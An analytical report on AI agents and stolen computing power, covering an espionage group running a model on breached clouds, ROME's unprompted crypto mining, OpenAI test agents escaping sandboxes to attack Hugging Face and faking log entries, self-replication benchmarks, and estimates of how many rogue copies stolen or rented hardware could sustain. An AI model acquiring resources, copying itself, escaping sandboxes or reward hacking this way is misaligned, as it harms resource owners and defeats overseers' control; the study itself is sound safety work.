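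The best-documented case appears in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published the same month. It concerns UNC6508, an espionage group with suspected links to China that has targeted medical, academic and military research institutions in North America. Ticong (2026) explains in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that the intruders installed an open-weight model, which anyone can download, in cloud environments they had already broken into. They could then run it on computing power that the victims paid for.

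According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), running its own model kept the group's prompts away from monitoring by commercial AI services. If that was the motive, at least one capable group considered the monitoring enough of a problem to work around it.

Google only suspects that UNC6508 was responsible, though Techzine reports it as fact. Neither Ticong nor SiliconANGLE reports which model ran, on what hardware, or for how long. A small model on one ordinary server would be much weaker evidence of what a rogue agent could do than a large model on a cluster of graphics cards.

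People also did the difficult work of breaking in, choosing the model and presumably telling it what to do, since Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack on real targets. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model could have broken into another network or moved itself if someone shut down its server. But the case shows that intruders can install and use a model on a victim's machines without any AI company's help.

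Other thieves have obtained some of the things an agent would need. SiliconANGLE reports that in April 2026 an attacker used an exposed GitHub credential to start servers with powerful graphics cards at a victim's expense. It doesn't say what the servers were for, which could have been mining, AI models or resale. In other cases, extortionists stole companies' AI models. One group stole a model and drug research from a healthcare company and threatened to publish both.

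An agent based on an open-weight model could download the weights, as UNC6508 apparently did, rather than steal them. If a company kept the weights secret, the agent would first have to copy them out of that company's systems.

Research institutions may be slow to notice such a model among their own heavy computing. Some of UNC6508's earlier break-ins went unnoticed for more than a year, though that figure refers to the group's general access, not to a running model. Ticong also warns that resetting a stolen password doesn't remove what the intruder has already set up. A victim who only reset the password would leave the model running and keep paying for the servers.

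## AI agents that used computing power without permission

Every theft described so far was a person's decision, but in two well-documented incidents AI agents took computing power without anyone telling them to, once during training and once during a test.

### ROME: mining on the developer's own graphics cards

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a model that Alibaba researchers built to carry out long programming tasks. They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task by running code on a server and the training program rewards successful attempts. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of forbidden network traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

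The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the activity kept returning at irregular times in several training runs. They compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records and found that the traffic occurred when the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to it. Although none of its tasks required it, the agent had diverted graphics cards from training to mining cryptocurrency and had opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address, which could have let someone outside control the server.

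Alibaba therefore paid for the mining, and its own firewall detected it. The paper doesn't report how many GPUs were used, for how long, or whose wallet received the coins.

It's also unclear why the agent mined. The paper calls the mining an "instrumental" side effect of training but doesn't say what purpose it served. Mining coins would not have earned the agent any reward, because the training program rewarded completed tasks. The agent may have been imitating its training data, which drew on about a million public code repositories, some of which presumably contained mining scripts. Or it may have run a program in which someone else had hidden a miner, like the disguised containers on Docker Hub. Outsiders can't determine the reason because the paper quotes none of the logs.

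### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got onto the internet from 8 July and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

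The agents ran code in 41 of the containers that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They also gained administrator-level access to one of its clusters and started new containers in others. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to study the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages through an improvised message board, and about 700 that joined the attack.

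The agents launched attacks on Hugging Face from a machine at Modal, a company that rents out cloud computing. A customer had set up a sandbox there that let anyone on the internet run code in it, Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, says in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The agents took full control of the customer's container and also relayed their internet traffic through it. They did not break into Modal's own systems.

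TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports compromised accounts at four services. According to Fortune (2026), the agents looked at two of the accounts but did nothing more with them. They used another, at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, to keep credentials and attack tools.

| Whose computing | What the agents used it for | When | Who noticed |
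|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Mining | Several training runs, undated | Alibaba Cloud's firewall |
| OpenAI (internal software library) | Exchanging messages, reaching the internet | May to July 2026 | OpenAI staff, from late May |
| Hugging Face | Running commands, copying data | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face |
| A Modal customer | Launching attacks, relaying traffic | In use on 12 July | OpenAI, while investigating |
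| A user of Organization 1 | Storing credentials and tools | 9 to 13 July | OpenAI, while investigating |

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not yet know whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its own data.

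On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its internal systems. The next day, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and realised that the company's own models were probably responsible. By then, 12 days had passed since the agents first reached the internet. Fortune, citing Reuters, had reported a gap of about a week.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious scanning of the internal network to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the software library and took it offline. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Charles Parks's cloud providers had likewise questioned his unusual usage without immediately shutting him down.

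Throughout the attack, the models ran on OpenAI's computers. The outside machines only ran programs, relayed traffic and stored files, which takes far less computing power than running a large model. Around the start of 12 July, many of the agents' runs ended, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference on the research model, which would have been harder if the model had been running on other people's servers.

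An agent's access could still outlast its run. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the software library, and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI staff then had to remove 22 administrator accounts and six groups of containers that the agents had created.

### Loss of control, or a task pursued too far

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the incident as a sign of loss of control and calls it a clear case of unauthorised resource acquisition. OpenAI says the agents were pursuing an assigned goal by forbidden means. They were trying to cheat on the test, a common problem known as reward hacking.

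Some of the test's tasks appear to have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the required answers, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

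Both descriptions fit the evidence. OpenAI gave the agents their goal but didn't know what they were doing, and the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The setting also mattered, since in OpenAI's later experiments the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products.

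Nothing in the agents' behaviour suggests that they were trying to keep themselves running. METR found that some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. It also found that several crashed or ended their own runs to give the others information, which an agent concerned with its own survival would be unlikely to do.

Neither incident shows an agent sustaining itself on stolen computing power. ROME mined on cards that Alibaba had already provided, and the paper reports no attempt to spend the coins. OpenAI's agents used other people's machines to pursue a task, but OpenAI kept paying to run the agents themselves. Sourbut (2026) likewise says in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents have broken out of their own environments and into other people's systems, but that full escape remains hypothetical.

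METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 other cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Some were nearly as severe as the actions needed to set up a minimal rogue deployment, a copy of an agent that runs without its developer's approval. But METR judges that keeping such a deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down is well beyond the abilities these agents showed.

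None of the 44 cases involved an agent effectively erasing evidence from its logs. By contrast, METR found that agents in the July attack had faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, although all the examples it identified were small tests.

### Can models obtain computing power and copy themselves?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed *RepliBench* in 2025 to test the skills an agent would need to spread on its own. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, copying model weights out of a protected system, setting up a copy on a new machine and keeping it running. The models tested could rent cloud servers, but struggled to pass identity checks or to set up copies that kept running reliably.

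In the results that AISI published that April, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This score counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeded only 7% of the time would still score about 52%:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

An agent that can try repeatedly may need only one success, but on a real network its failed attempts could alert defenders.

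AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives newer results, from the third quarter of 2025. The models were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at setting up copies and keeping access. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success rates on AISI's self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory, and it had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to copy itself.

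RepliBench tests these skills separately. In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told each model to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of a model there. The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

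| Model | Successes | Share of all runs | Share of runs without a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 | 15% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 27% | 33% |

Air and colleagues report the last column, which measures ability better than the share of all runs. That share is lower for most of the models because they sometimes refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of its 82. Refusals would offer little protection if somebody trained a model not to refuse.

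Given a single starting instruction, Qwen3.6-27B also copied itself from a server in Canada to one in the United States, then Finland, and then India. Each copy broke into the next machine and started a new copy there. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each.

Copying a large file between continents was therefore not a major obstacle. Suitable machines would be harder to find outside the test. Each target in the chain had a powerful Nvidia graphics card, an easily exploited flaw and no other defences. Most of Smominru's victims were small servers, and clusters like those the ShadowRay attackers captured are much rarer.

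A small enough model might not need such hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study for Anthropic published in October, examined whether a model could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested.

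Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps needed to spread, but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to do the same by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. However, the results depend heavily on the test, since Qwen3.6-27B had already completed the sequence set by Air and colleagues in a third of its attempts.

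These tests measure whether models can copy themselves, not whether they would choose to. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they had access to a cluster and were under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar test, in which an automatic process periodically shuts down parts of a service that the agent has to keep running. An agent that copies itself in that situation may be breaking a rule, but, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it is still working on its assigned task.

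## How many agents stolen computing power could run

In tests, models can already copy themselves onto vulnerable machines, but a copy is useful only if the machine can run it at a reasonable speed. Most machines that cryptojackers have hijacked could not run a large model that fast.

### Why mining spreads over weak machines and AI models don't

In cryptocurrency mining, every hash is a separate attempt, so a machine that is slow or disappears doesn't slow the others. Ten thousand computers therefore mine as much as a hundred that are each a hundred times faster.

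A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. For every token, the processor has to read the model's weights from memory and calculate with them, so the weights need to be in memory it can read quickly.

Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts. One is DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which anyone can download. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, it has 552 billion weights but uses only 16 billion for each token. The selection changes from one token to the next, so all 552 billion have to be available. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, they take up 276 gigabytes. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists another 196 billion weights in a separate component, which would add 98 gigabytes. The calculations below leave out this component, which slightly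 favours the agent.

### How fast one machine could write

When a machine writes a single stream of text, reading the weights usually takes longer than calculating with them. This sets an upper limit on speed:

**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token**

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can read from memory each second. For every token V4.1-Flash generates, the processor must read 16 billion weights of half a byte each, or 8 gigabytes.

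Assume an office PC has 16 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second. If the model fitted, the PC could write at most

50 ÷ 8 ≈ 6 tokens per second

But the model needs 17 times as much memory as the PC has. The PC could read the weights from its disk instead, at perhaps 3 gigabytes per second. A token would then take up to 2.7 seconds, and a 1,000-token answer about 44 minutes.

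Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for racks that link 72 of Nvidia's GB300 graphics processors. Each processor's share is about 288 gigabytes of memory and 8,000 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. V4.1-Flash would just fit on one, with a limit of

8,000 ÷ 8 = 1,000 tokens per second

Real systems are slower. When Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 test runs of a similar model, it found that chips used about 30% of their bandwidth and lost another 5 milliseconds on each token. With those figures, a token would take 8.3 milliseconds instead of one, or about 120 tokens per second.

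An office PC could run a much smaller model, such as one with 9 billion parameters, the size Zhou and Freeman tried on cheap internet-connected devices.

| Machine | Parameters | Size of weights | Fits in memory? | Upper limit, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office PC | 552 billion | 276 GB | No | 6, if it fitted |
| Office PC | 9 billion | 4.5 GB | Yes | 11 |
| One GB300 | 552 billion | 276 GB | Barely | 1,000 |
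| One GB300 | 9 billion | 4.5 GB | Yes | About 1,800 |

The PC would also be slow to read. A model processes many input tokens at once, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Each token takes about two operations for each weight in use, so a 9-billion-parameter model needs 144 trillion operations to read 8,000 tokens. If the office processor manages 200 billion operations a second, reading them takes 12 minutes. An agent reads constantly, because every file it opens and every command it runs adds new text. It can save and reuse its processing of earlier text, but each long new file would delay it by minutes.

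### Splitting a model over many PCs

An agent could divide V4.1-Flash among 23 office PCs, each holding 12 gigabytes of the weights. But a model's layers run one after another, so every token would pass through all 23 machines. If each transfer over the internet took 50 milliseconds, the transfers alone would take 1.15 seconds per token. The PCs could process several texts at once, raising their total output, but each agent would still get less than one token a second.

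A group of 23 machines would also lose about one a day if they were patched as quickly as the infected MikroTik routers, half of which were patched within 18 days. Each time, the agent would have to load 12 gigabytes of weights onto a replacement before it could continue.

PCs in the same building could exchange data much faster. But the 90,000 machines that the Smominru botnet infected in August 2019 were spread over more than 4,900 networks, about 18 per network on average. A typical network would have had too few infected machines to hold the model, even if all of them had been office PCs with memory to spare.

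### Why a rack can serve hundreds of users

A data-centre processor can read a model's weights once and use them to write the next token for many users. Epoch AI calculated how long this reading takes on a rack of 72 GB200s, the slightly older version of the GB300, running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Over 1,000 tokens of output, reading the weights takes 868 milliseconds in total, and each user adds only half a millisecond for reading the stored calculations on that user's text.

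The rack's total output therefore rises with the number of simultaneous users until there are about 870, when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Longer inputs lower this limit, to 130 users for inputs of 25,000 tokens. After allowing for inefficiencies, Epoch AI estimates the rack's output at 400,000 tokens per second for 8,000-token inputs.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, measures how many agents a system can serve at once by replaying recorded coding sessions. In the results NVIDIA reports for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at about 30 tokens per second for each agent, a GB300 system served 57.5 agents per processor, while a system of older H200 processors served 1.4.

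Both figures are averages over many linked processors. A thief with a single H200 could not run 1.4 agents, because a model this large has to be spread over several processors. DeepSeek has since retired V4 Pro, but it can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

### A botnet the size of Smominru

Proofpoint counted more than 526,000 machines in the Smominru botnet in early 2018. The botnet could have run far fewer agents than it had machines.

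Hardly any of the machines could have run a model like V4.1-Flash. In the 2019 infections, only about 200 of 90,000 machines had more than eight processor cores. At that rate, about 1,200 of the 526,000 machines would have had that many, and even those might not have had a suitable graphics card. The agents would have to use something like the 9-billion-parameter model.

Many of the machines also did little work, since they earned only 1.6 cents a day each instead of the 25 cents that Talos expected. If that whole gap came from machines that weren't mining or that Proofpoint counted twice, the botnet had the working power of about 34,000 machines running all the time. At the office PC's limit, they would write

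34,000 × 11 = 374,000 tokens per second

This is slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for one GB200 rack, which would be running a model with about a hundred times as many parameters. The comparison also favours the botnet, because it ignores the time the PCs spend reading. Talos may have expected too much, in which case more of the machines were working. But even if all 526,000 ran at the limit all day, they would match only about 14 racks.

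### How many copies would run at once

An agent that lives on stolen machines keeps losing them. If it takes new ones at a steady rate, its population settles where gains equal losses:

**running copies = new machines taken per day × average days before loss × copies per machine**

An agent that takes 100 machines a day and keeps each for ten days will hold about 1,000 at any time. In August 2019, Smominru infected 4,700 machines a day, by Harpaz's count. If half of them disappeared every 18 days, as with the routers, the average machine would last 26 days, and the botnet would hold about 122,000. (The formula needs the average, which is longer than the 18-day midpoint because some infections last for months.)

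Only a small fraction of those machines could run a large model, so the next table counts only servers with eight suitable graphics processors. The numbers of copies are based on benchmark results for H200s and GB300s, on the generous assumption that eight processors perform as well on their own as they would within a larger system. The other inputs are invented.

| Input | Low case | High case | High ÷ low |
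|---|---|---|---|
| New servers per day | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Average days before loss | 2 | 30 | 15 |
| Copies per server | 11 | 460 | 42 |
| **Running copies** | **110** | **276,000** | **About 2,500** |

Doubling any of the inputs doubles the result, so the input with the widest range matters most. In this estimate, that is the number of copies per server, which depends on the hardware. An agent would gain more by moving from H200s to GB300s than by breaking into ten times as many H200 servers.

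How long the agent keeps its machines could matter more on a hijacked cloud account, because a theft that lasts until the monthly invoice can run 360 times as long as one that an alert stops after two hours.

The high case is unlikely because its favourable assumptions conflict. It requires 600 servers with 4,800 of the newest processors, held for a month on average. Renting that many processors would cost $10 million to $14 million a month even at the $3 to $4 an hour charged for older A100 cards. Owners of such expensive hardware have good reason to watch it, so an agent would probably lose it sooner than it would lose a neglected office server.

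The formula also assumes a steady supply of new machines. If the copies search for targets, their number grows as long as each copy breaks into more than one new machine before losing its own. Air and colleagues measured 54 minutes per step, which would give a copy that lasted two days time for about 53 break-ins. But on the open internet an agent would spend most of its time searching for machines as suitable as the targets in that test, and growth would stop when it ran out of them.

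### Compared with the world's supply

Epoch AI estimates how fast all of the world's GB200 and GB300 processors could have written at the end of 2025 if every one had been running Kimi K2.6. The answer depends heavily on how much each user asks the model to read:

| Input per request | Output of all GB200s and GB300s |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens per second |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens per second |
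| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens per second |

These processors made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Requests from coding agents average around 25,000 tokens of input, so 6 billion tokens per second is the best figure for comparison. At 30 tokens per second each, the 276,000 agents in the high case would write 8.3 million tokens per second, or 0.14% of that total. The 110 agents in the low case would write less than a millionth of it. These shares are approximate because the models differ.

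*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro, or tens to hundreds of millions on the most capable models. The 276,000 agents in the high case are about 0.015% of that 1.9 billion. But an agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, more than four times as long as a full-time employee, so 276,000 agents would work as many hours as nearly 1.2 million full-time employees.

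The number of agents a thief could run with a fixed share of the world's hardware is also rising quickly. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity grew faster because newer processors run agents much more efficiently. A thief who kept taking the same share could therefore run more than four times as many agents a year later.

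### Earning money and renting

An agent that pays for its servers doesn't have to replace them whenever an owner installs a patch. Its population depends on what it earns:

**copies it can keep running = net income per day ÷ rent per copy per day**

METR followed this route from income to compute in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) and found no decisive barrier.

The rent per copy varies as much as the number of copies per server. If an H200 costs $3.50 an hour and a GB300 costs $7, then at the benchmark's averages a copy would cost about $60 a day on H200s but only $2.92 on GB300s. Getting the lower price requires renting close to a full rack of GB300s, which would cost about $12,000 a day and run about 4,100 copies. An agent just starting out could more easily afford one server with eight H200s, which would cost $672 a day and run 11 copies.

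The illicit mining that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil measured brought in a total of about $12 million a year. At these rental prices, that would have paid for about 550 agents on H200s or 11,000 on GB300s. Running more rogue agents would require a more lucrative source of income than mining.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, describes a growing population of rogue AIs. A capable model becomes available for anyone to download in mid-2026, and people release copies with starting money and instructions to earn more. About 70% of the rogue AIs focus solely on making money, legally or illegally, and spend most of it on more computing power. The scenario has about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026 and a million by early 2027.

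No such population had come to public notice by the end of November 2026. The hardware for one exists, since 100,000 agents would fit on about 1,700 GB300s (24 racks) or about 71,000 H200s. At the hypothetical rental prices, the agents would have to earn between $107 million and $2.2 billion a year, at least nine times the measured revenue of the mining trade.

Even the scenario predicts no more than a few million rogue AIs, because a model that could match people at many tasks would be too large to run in greater numbers. That reasoning holds for any fixed set of machines, but the limit rises as hardware improves and smaller models become more capable.

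Agents look more likely to reach a large number by renting servers than by stealing them. The victim of a theft is paying for the computing power and wants it back, whereas a provider has a reason to keep a paying customer's server running. Mining pools tolerated botnets for much the same reason. In the scenario, cloud providers who profit from rogue AIs oppose stricter identity checks. One provider, or an employee there, realises that an advanced AI is renting its servers, then copies the AI's weights and sells access to the model instead of telling the authorities.

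An agent might still steal computing power first, since a few weeks on stolen servers could give it time to earn the money it needs to rent. Or it might rent on credit, as Charles Parks did.

An agent might also find suitable hardware inside the company that developed it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses this kind of rogue deployment and suggests that an agent's motive could come from training that rewards models for solving problems by any available means. If an agent diverted 100 GB300s from a company's data centre, it could run 5,750 copies at the benchmark's average. It would already have the weights nearby, and there would be no outside bill, though the company could shut everything down once it noticed.

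### What could keep the number small

Suitable processors are scarce, and they may be getting scarcer. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows 3.4-fold. Companies that have to wait for processors are likely to notice when someone else is using some of theirs. Scarcity also raises rental prices, so an agent's income would buy less computing power.

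But owners do not always protect scarce computing power. The number of Ray servers open to attack grew even as AI hardware became more valuable.

Human thieves would also be competitors, and their scripts already shut down rival programs. An agent that took over a graphics card would deprive a miner or reseller of income, though it might be able to buy access from a reseller instead.

Defenders can use AI too, and at present they have better models than an agent could download. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. In Epoch's polls, US adults were no more likely to have experienced a cyber incident in September 2026 than in June. The polls are weak evidence about company servers, though, which an agent would want far more than home computers.

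A better model helps defenders only if they act on what it finds. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 attacked six recent versions of Firefox. It worked out the flaws from security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 per version. Such attacks put pressure on owners to install patches within days. Many of Smominru's victims had gone more than two years without doing so.

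The long survival of mining botnets is the best reason to doubt that defenders would quickly eliminate a population of rogue agents. But the botnets may have survived mainly because few people tried very hard to stop them. A hidden miner often costs a machine's owner so little that removing it isn't urgent. Governments would probably put much more effort into stopping an AI system that was spreading out of control. METR judged that the agents it reviewed in 2026 were far from able to withstand such an effort.

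About 72% of the computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, Bogaart and colleagues report, so two governments have authority over most of the processors that could run a large model. That would help them reach agents running on large models. They would find it much harder to reach small models on office PCs and home devices, which are scattered across the world as Smominru's victims were.

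## Who pays for stolen computing power

Who pays for stolen computing power depends on what the thief hijacked. Mining on infected PCs spreads the cost over thousands of owners, while one hijacked cloud account can leave one company with a ruinous bill.

### Home computers and browsers

The owner of an infected PC pays for electricity and extra wear, and also loses time. The hypothetical desktop from the first section draws 100 watts, so a 30-day month of constant mining adds $8.64 to the electricity bill. A $600 computer that lasts five years costs $10 a month. If mining makes it fail after four years, it costs $12.50 a month, or $2.50 more.

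Lost time could easily cost more than electricity and wear together. Someone who earns $20 an hour and is delayed five minutes on each of 22 working days loses about $37 worth of time. On these figures, the owner loses about $48 a month in total, while the thief earns $3.84.

Browser mining costs each visitor almost nothing, so no single visitor has much reason to complain. At the same wattage, a three-minute visit uses about 0.06 cents of electricity. A thousand visits cost the visitors 60 cents in total and earned the site's owner between 4 and 20 cents.

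### What the contracts say

Cloud providers bill customers for all use of their accounts, including use by thieves. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, has the most explicit terms, which make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement.

The AWS agreement also limits most claims between the two sides to what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. The limit does not apply to fees, so the bill for a theft is not capped. A customer who normally spends $180 a month could claim at most $2,160 from AWS.

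Google Cloud (2026) likewise makes customers responsible for the security of their passwords and API keys and for "any use" of their accounts. It promises refunds only for its own billing errors, and only as credit towards future use. A stolen key doesn't cause a billing error, because Google still counts the thief's requests correctly. Google sells access to its Gemini AI models through these accounts and has applied the same rule to stolen Gemini keys.

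(In October 2025, Google Cloud added a section titled "No Refunds". It belongs to the part of the terms on ending the contract, so it probably has little to do with stolen keys.)

Microsoft has an older agreement for its cloud service, Azure, that still applies in some countries. Under it, customers must keep their passwords secret and report misuse promptly, and pay-as-you-go customers are charged for actual usage. Microsoft doesn't specify there who pays for a thief's usage, but the customer would struggle to argue that the charges don't apply.

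Many companies buy Azure through resellers, and Microsoft holds the resellers financially responsible for fraud. But Microsoft may give a one-time credit for up to the first 30 days of charges from a hijacked account. The reseller has to ask within 60 days of the first fraudulent use, even if nobody had noticed the theft by then. It must also have already been requiring a second proof of identity from all its administrators when the theft began.

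Microsoft offers this credit only for thefts since April 2023. *Azure compromised account* (Chris, 2023) describes an earlier case in which a thief ran up more than $50,000 in charges on a customer's account in three days, and Microsoft refused to give a refund.

When a thief opens the account himself, the provider has nobody else to bill. Microsoft gives new Azure customers a $200 credit to use within 30 days, so a thief with 1,000 fake accounts could take up to $200,000 of computing at list price. Charles Parks left his two cloud providers with $3.5 million in unpaid bills.

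### Disputed Gemini bills

Unit 42 writes that victims of stolen AI keys have "very little recourse" to recover the money, and that the cost could bankrupt smaller businesses. Disputes over Gemini bills in 2026 mostly support this, though some customers got part of their money back.

In July, someone sent 1,041,183 requests through one customer's account in 90 minutes, at a cost of $13,946. According to the customer's account, *Final denial on the $13,946 unauthorized Gemini charges* (2026), Google refused a refund three times for three different reasons:

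1. On 30 July, it found no evidence of abuse.
2. On 1 August, it wrote that account holders are responsible even if someone else may have gained access.
3. On 5 August, it called the usage valid and closed the case.

Google's safety team had flagged the same traffic on 10 July as a possible break-in and reduced the customer's quotas. The customer paid under protest, because its live services ran on the same billing account.

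The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* describes a developer who received an alert in March that Google had charged him $3,000. Google charged another $5,000 within five minutes, while he was still looking for the cause, and the total reached $10,138. Nearly all of it was for generating videos and images, which his product didn't do. Google told him it had found no evidence of fraud, and it was still refusing a refund when The Register published his story.

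Another customer reported a goodwill credit of about $7,040 against charges of $9,337. The customer had removed the stolen key within 44 minutes of Google's warning, and Google had classified the incident as a hijacking.

Others were less successful. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that the Mexican team with the $82,314 bill had received no adjustment by 5 March. The customer who wrote *Unauthorized Gemini API usage caused $3,700 bill* was still waiting for an answer. Google refused a $213 refund to the developer who wrote *Gemini API Billing Spike ($213)*. The developer says Google had confirmed the unauthorised use.

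These accounts come mostly from customers, and people who get a quick refund have little reason to post about it, so refunds are probably more common than these accounts suggest. *Surprise AI bills leave AWS and Google Cloud users aghast* (Vigliarolo, 2026) reports that Amazon's customers have received surprise AI bills too. Unit 42 is right that victims have almost no contractual right to a refund. Providers do waive some charges, but customers can't predict which ones.

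### The bill and the real cost

A provider can often waive a bill for much less than its face value. Suppose a thief runs 100 Nvidia H200 processors for a day at the $3.50 an hour used earlier. The bill is

100 × 24 × $3.50 = $8,400

If the processors would otherwise have been idle, the provider's main extra cost is electricity. At 1 kilowatt per processor, including cooling, and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $240, or about 3% of the bill. If paying customers were waiting for the processors, the provider could lose the full $8,400 in sales, and those customers would have to wait longer or buy elsewhere.

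Graphics processors for AI are scarce, so stealing time on them is more likely to displace paying customers than mining cryptocurrency on hijacked ordinary servers. Stolen requests to an AI model can also displace customers, because a model company with no spare capacity has to slow down or refuse other people's requests.

Waiving a charge moves the loss from the customer to the provider, which has already paid for the electricity and may have lost sales. The provider can rarely recover the money from the thief, though it may raise prices for other customers to cover some of the loss. A refund given as credit costs the provider less than cash if the customer spends it on capacity that would have been idle. The customer with the $13,946 bill had asked only for a credit.

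The victim's bill is also a poor measure of what the thief gained. TeamTNT's mining, for example, cost victims an estimated $53 for each dollar it earned. Some attackers don't want the computing at all. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes "cost harvesting", in which attackers use a company's AI services in order to increase its bill.

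### Who could prevent the theft most cheaply

| Theft | Who pays first | Who could prevent it cheaply | Does that party bear the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining on infected PCs | Owner | Owner, by installing updates | Yes, often without noticing |
| Browser mining | Visitors | Website owner | No |
| Hijacked cloud account | Customer | Customer and provider | Customer: yes. Provider: only if it waives the bill or can't collect it |
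| Free trial or false name | Provider | Provider | Yes |

Customers can protect their keys with little effort, and only they know who should have access. But if a customer has hundreds of keys, a single leaked one is enough to let a thief in. The provider is better placed to limit the damage because it can see the spending as it happens, compare it with the customer's normal use and stop it. Google's terms allow it to suspend an account immediately if it suspects unauthorised access, but don't require it to.

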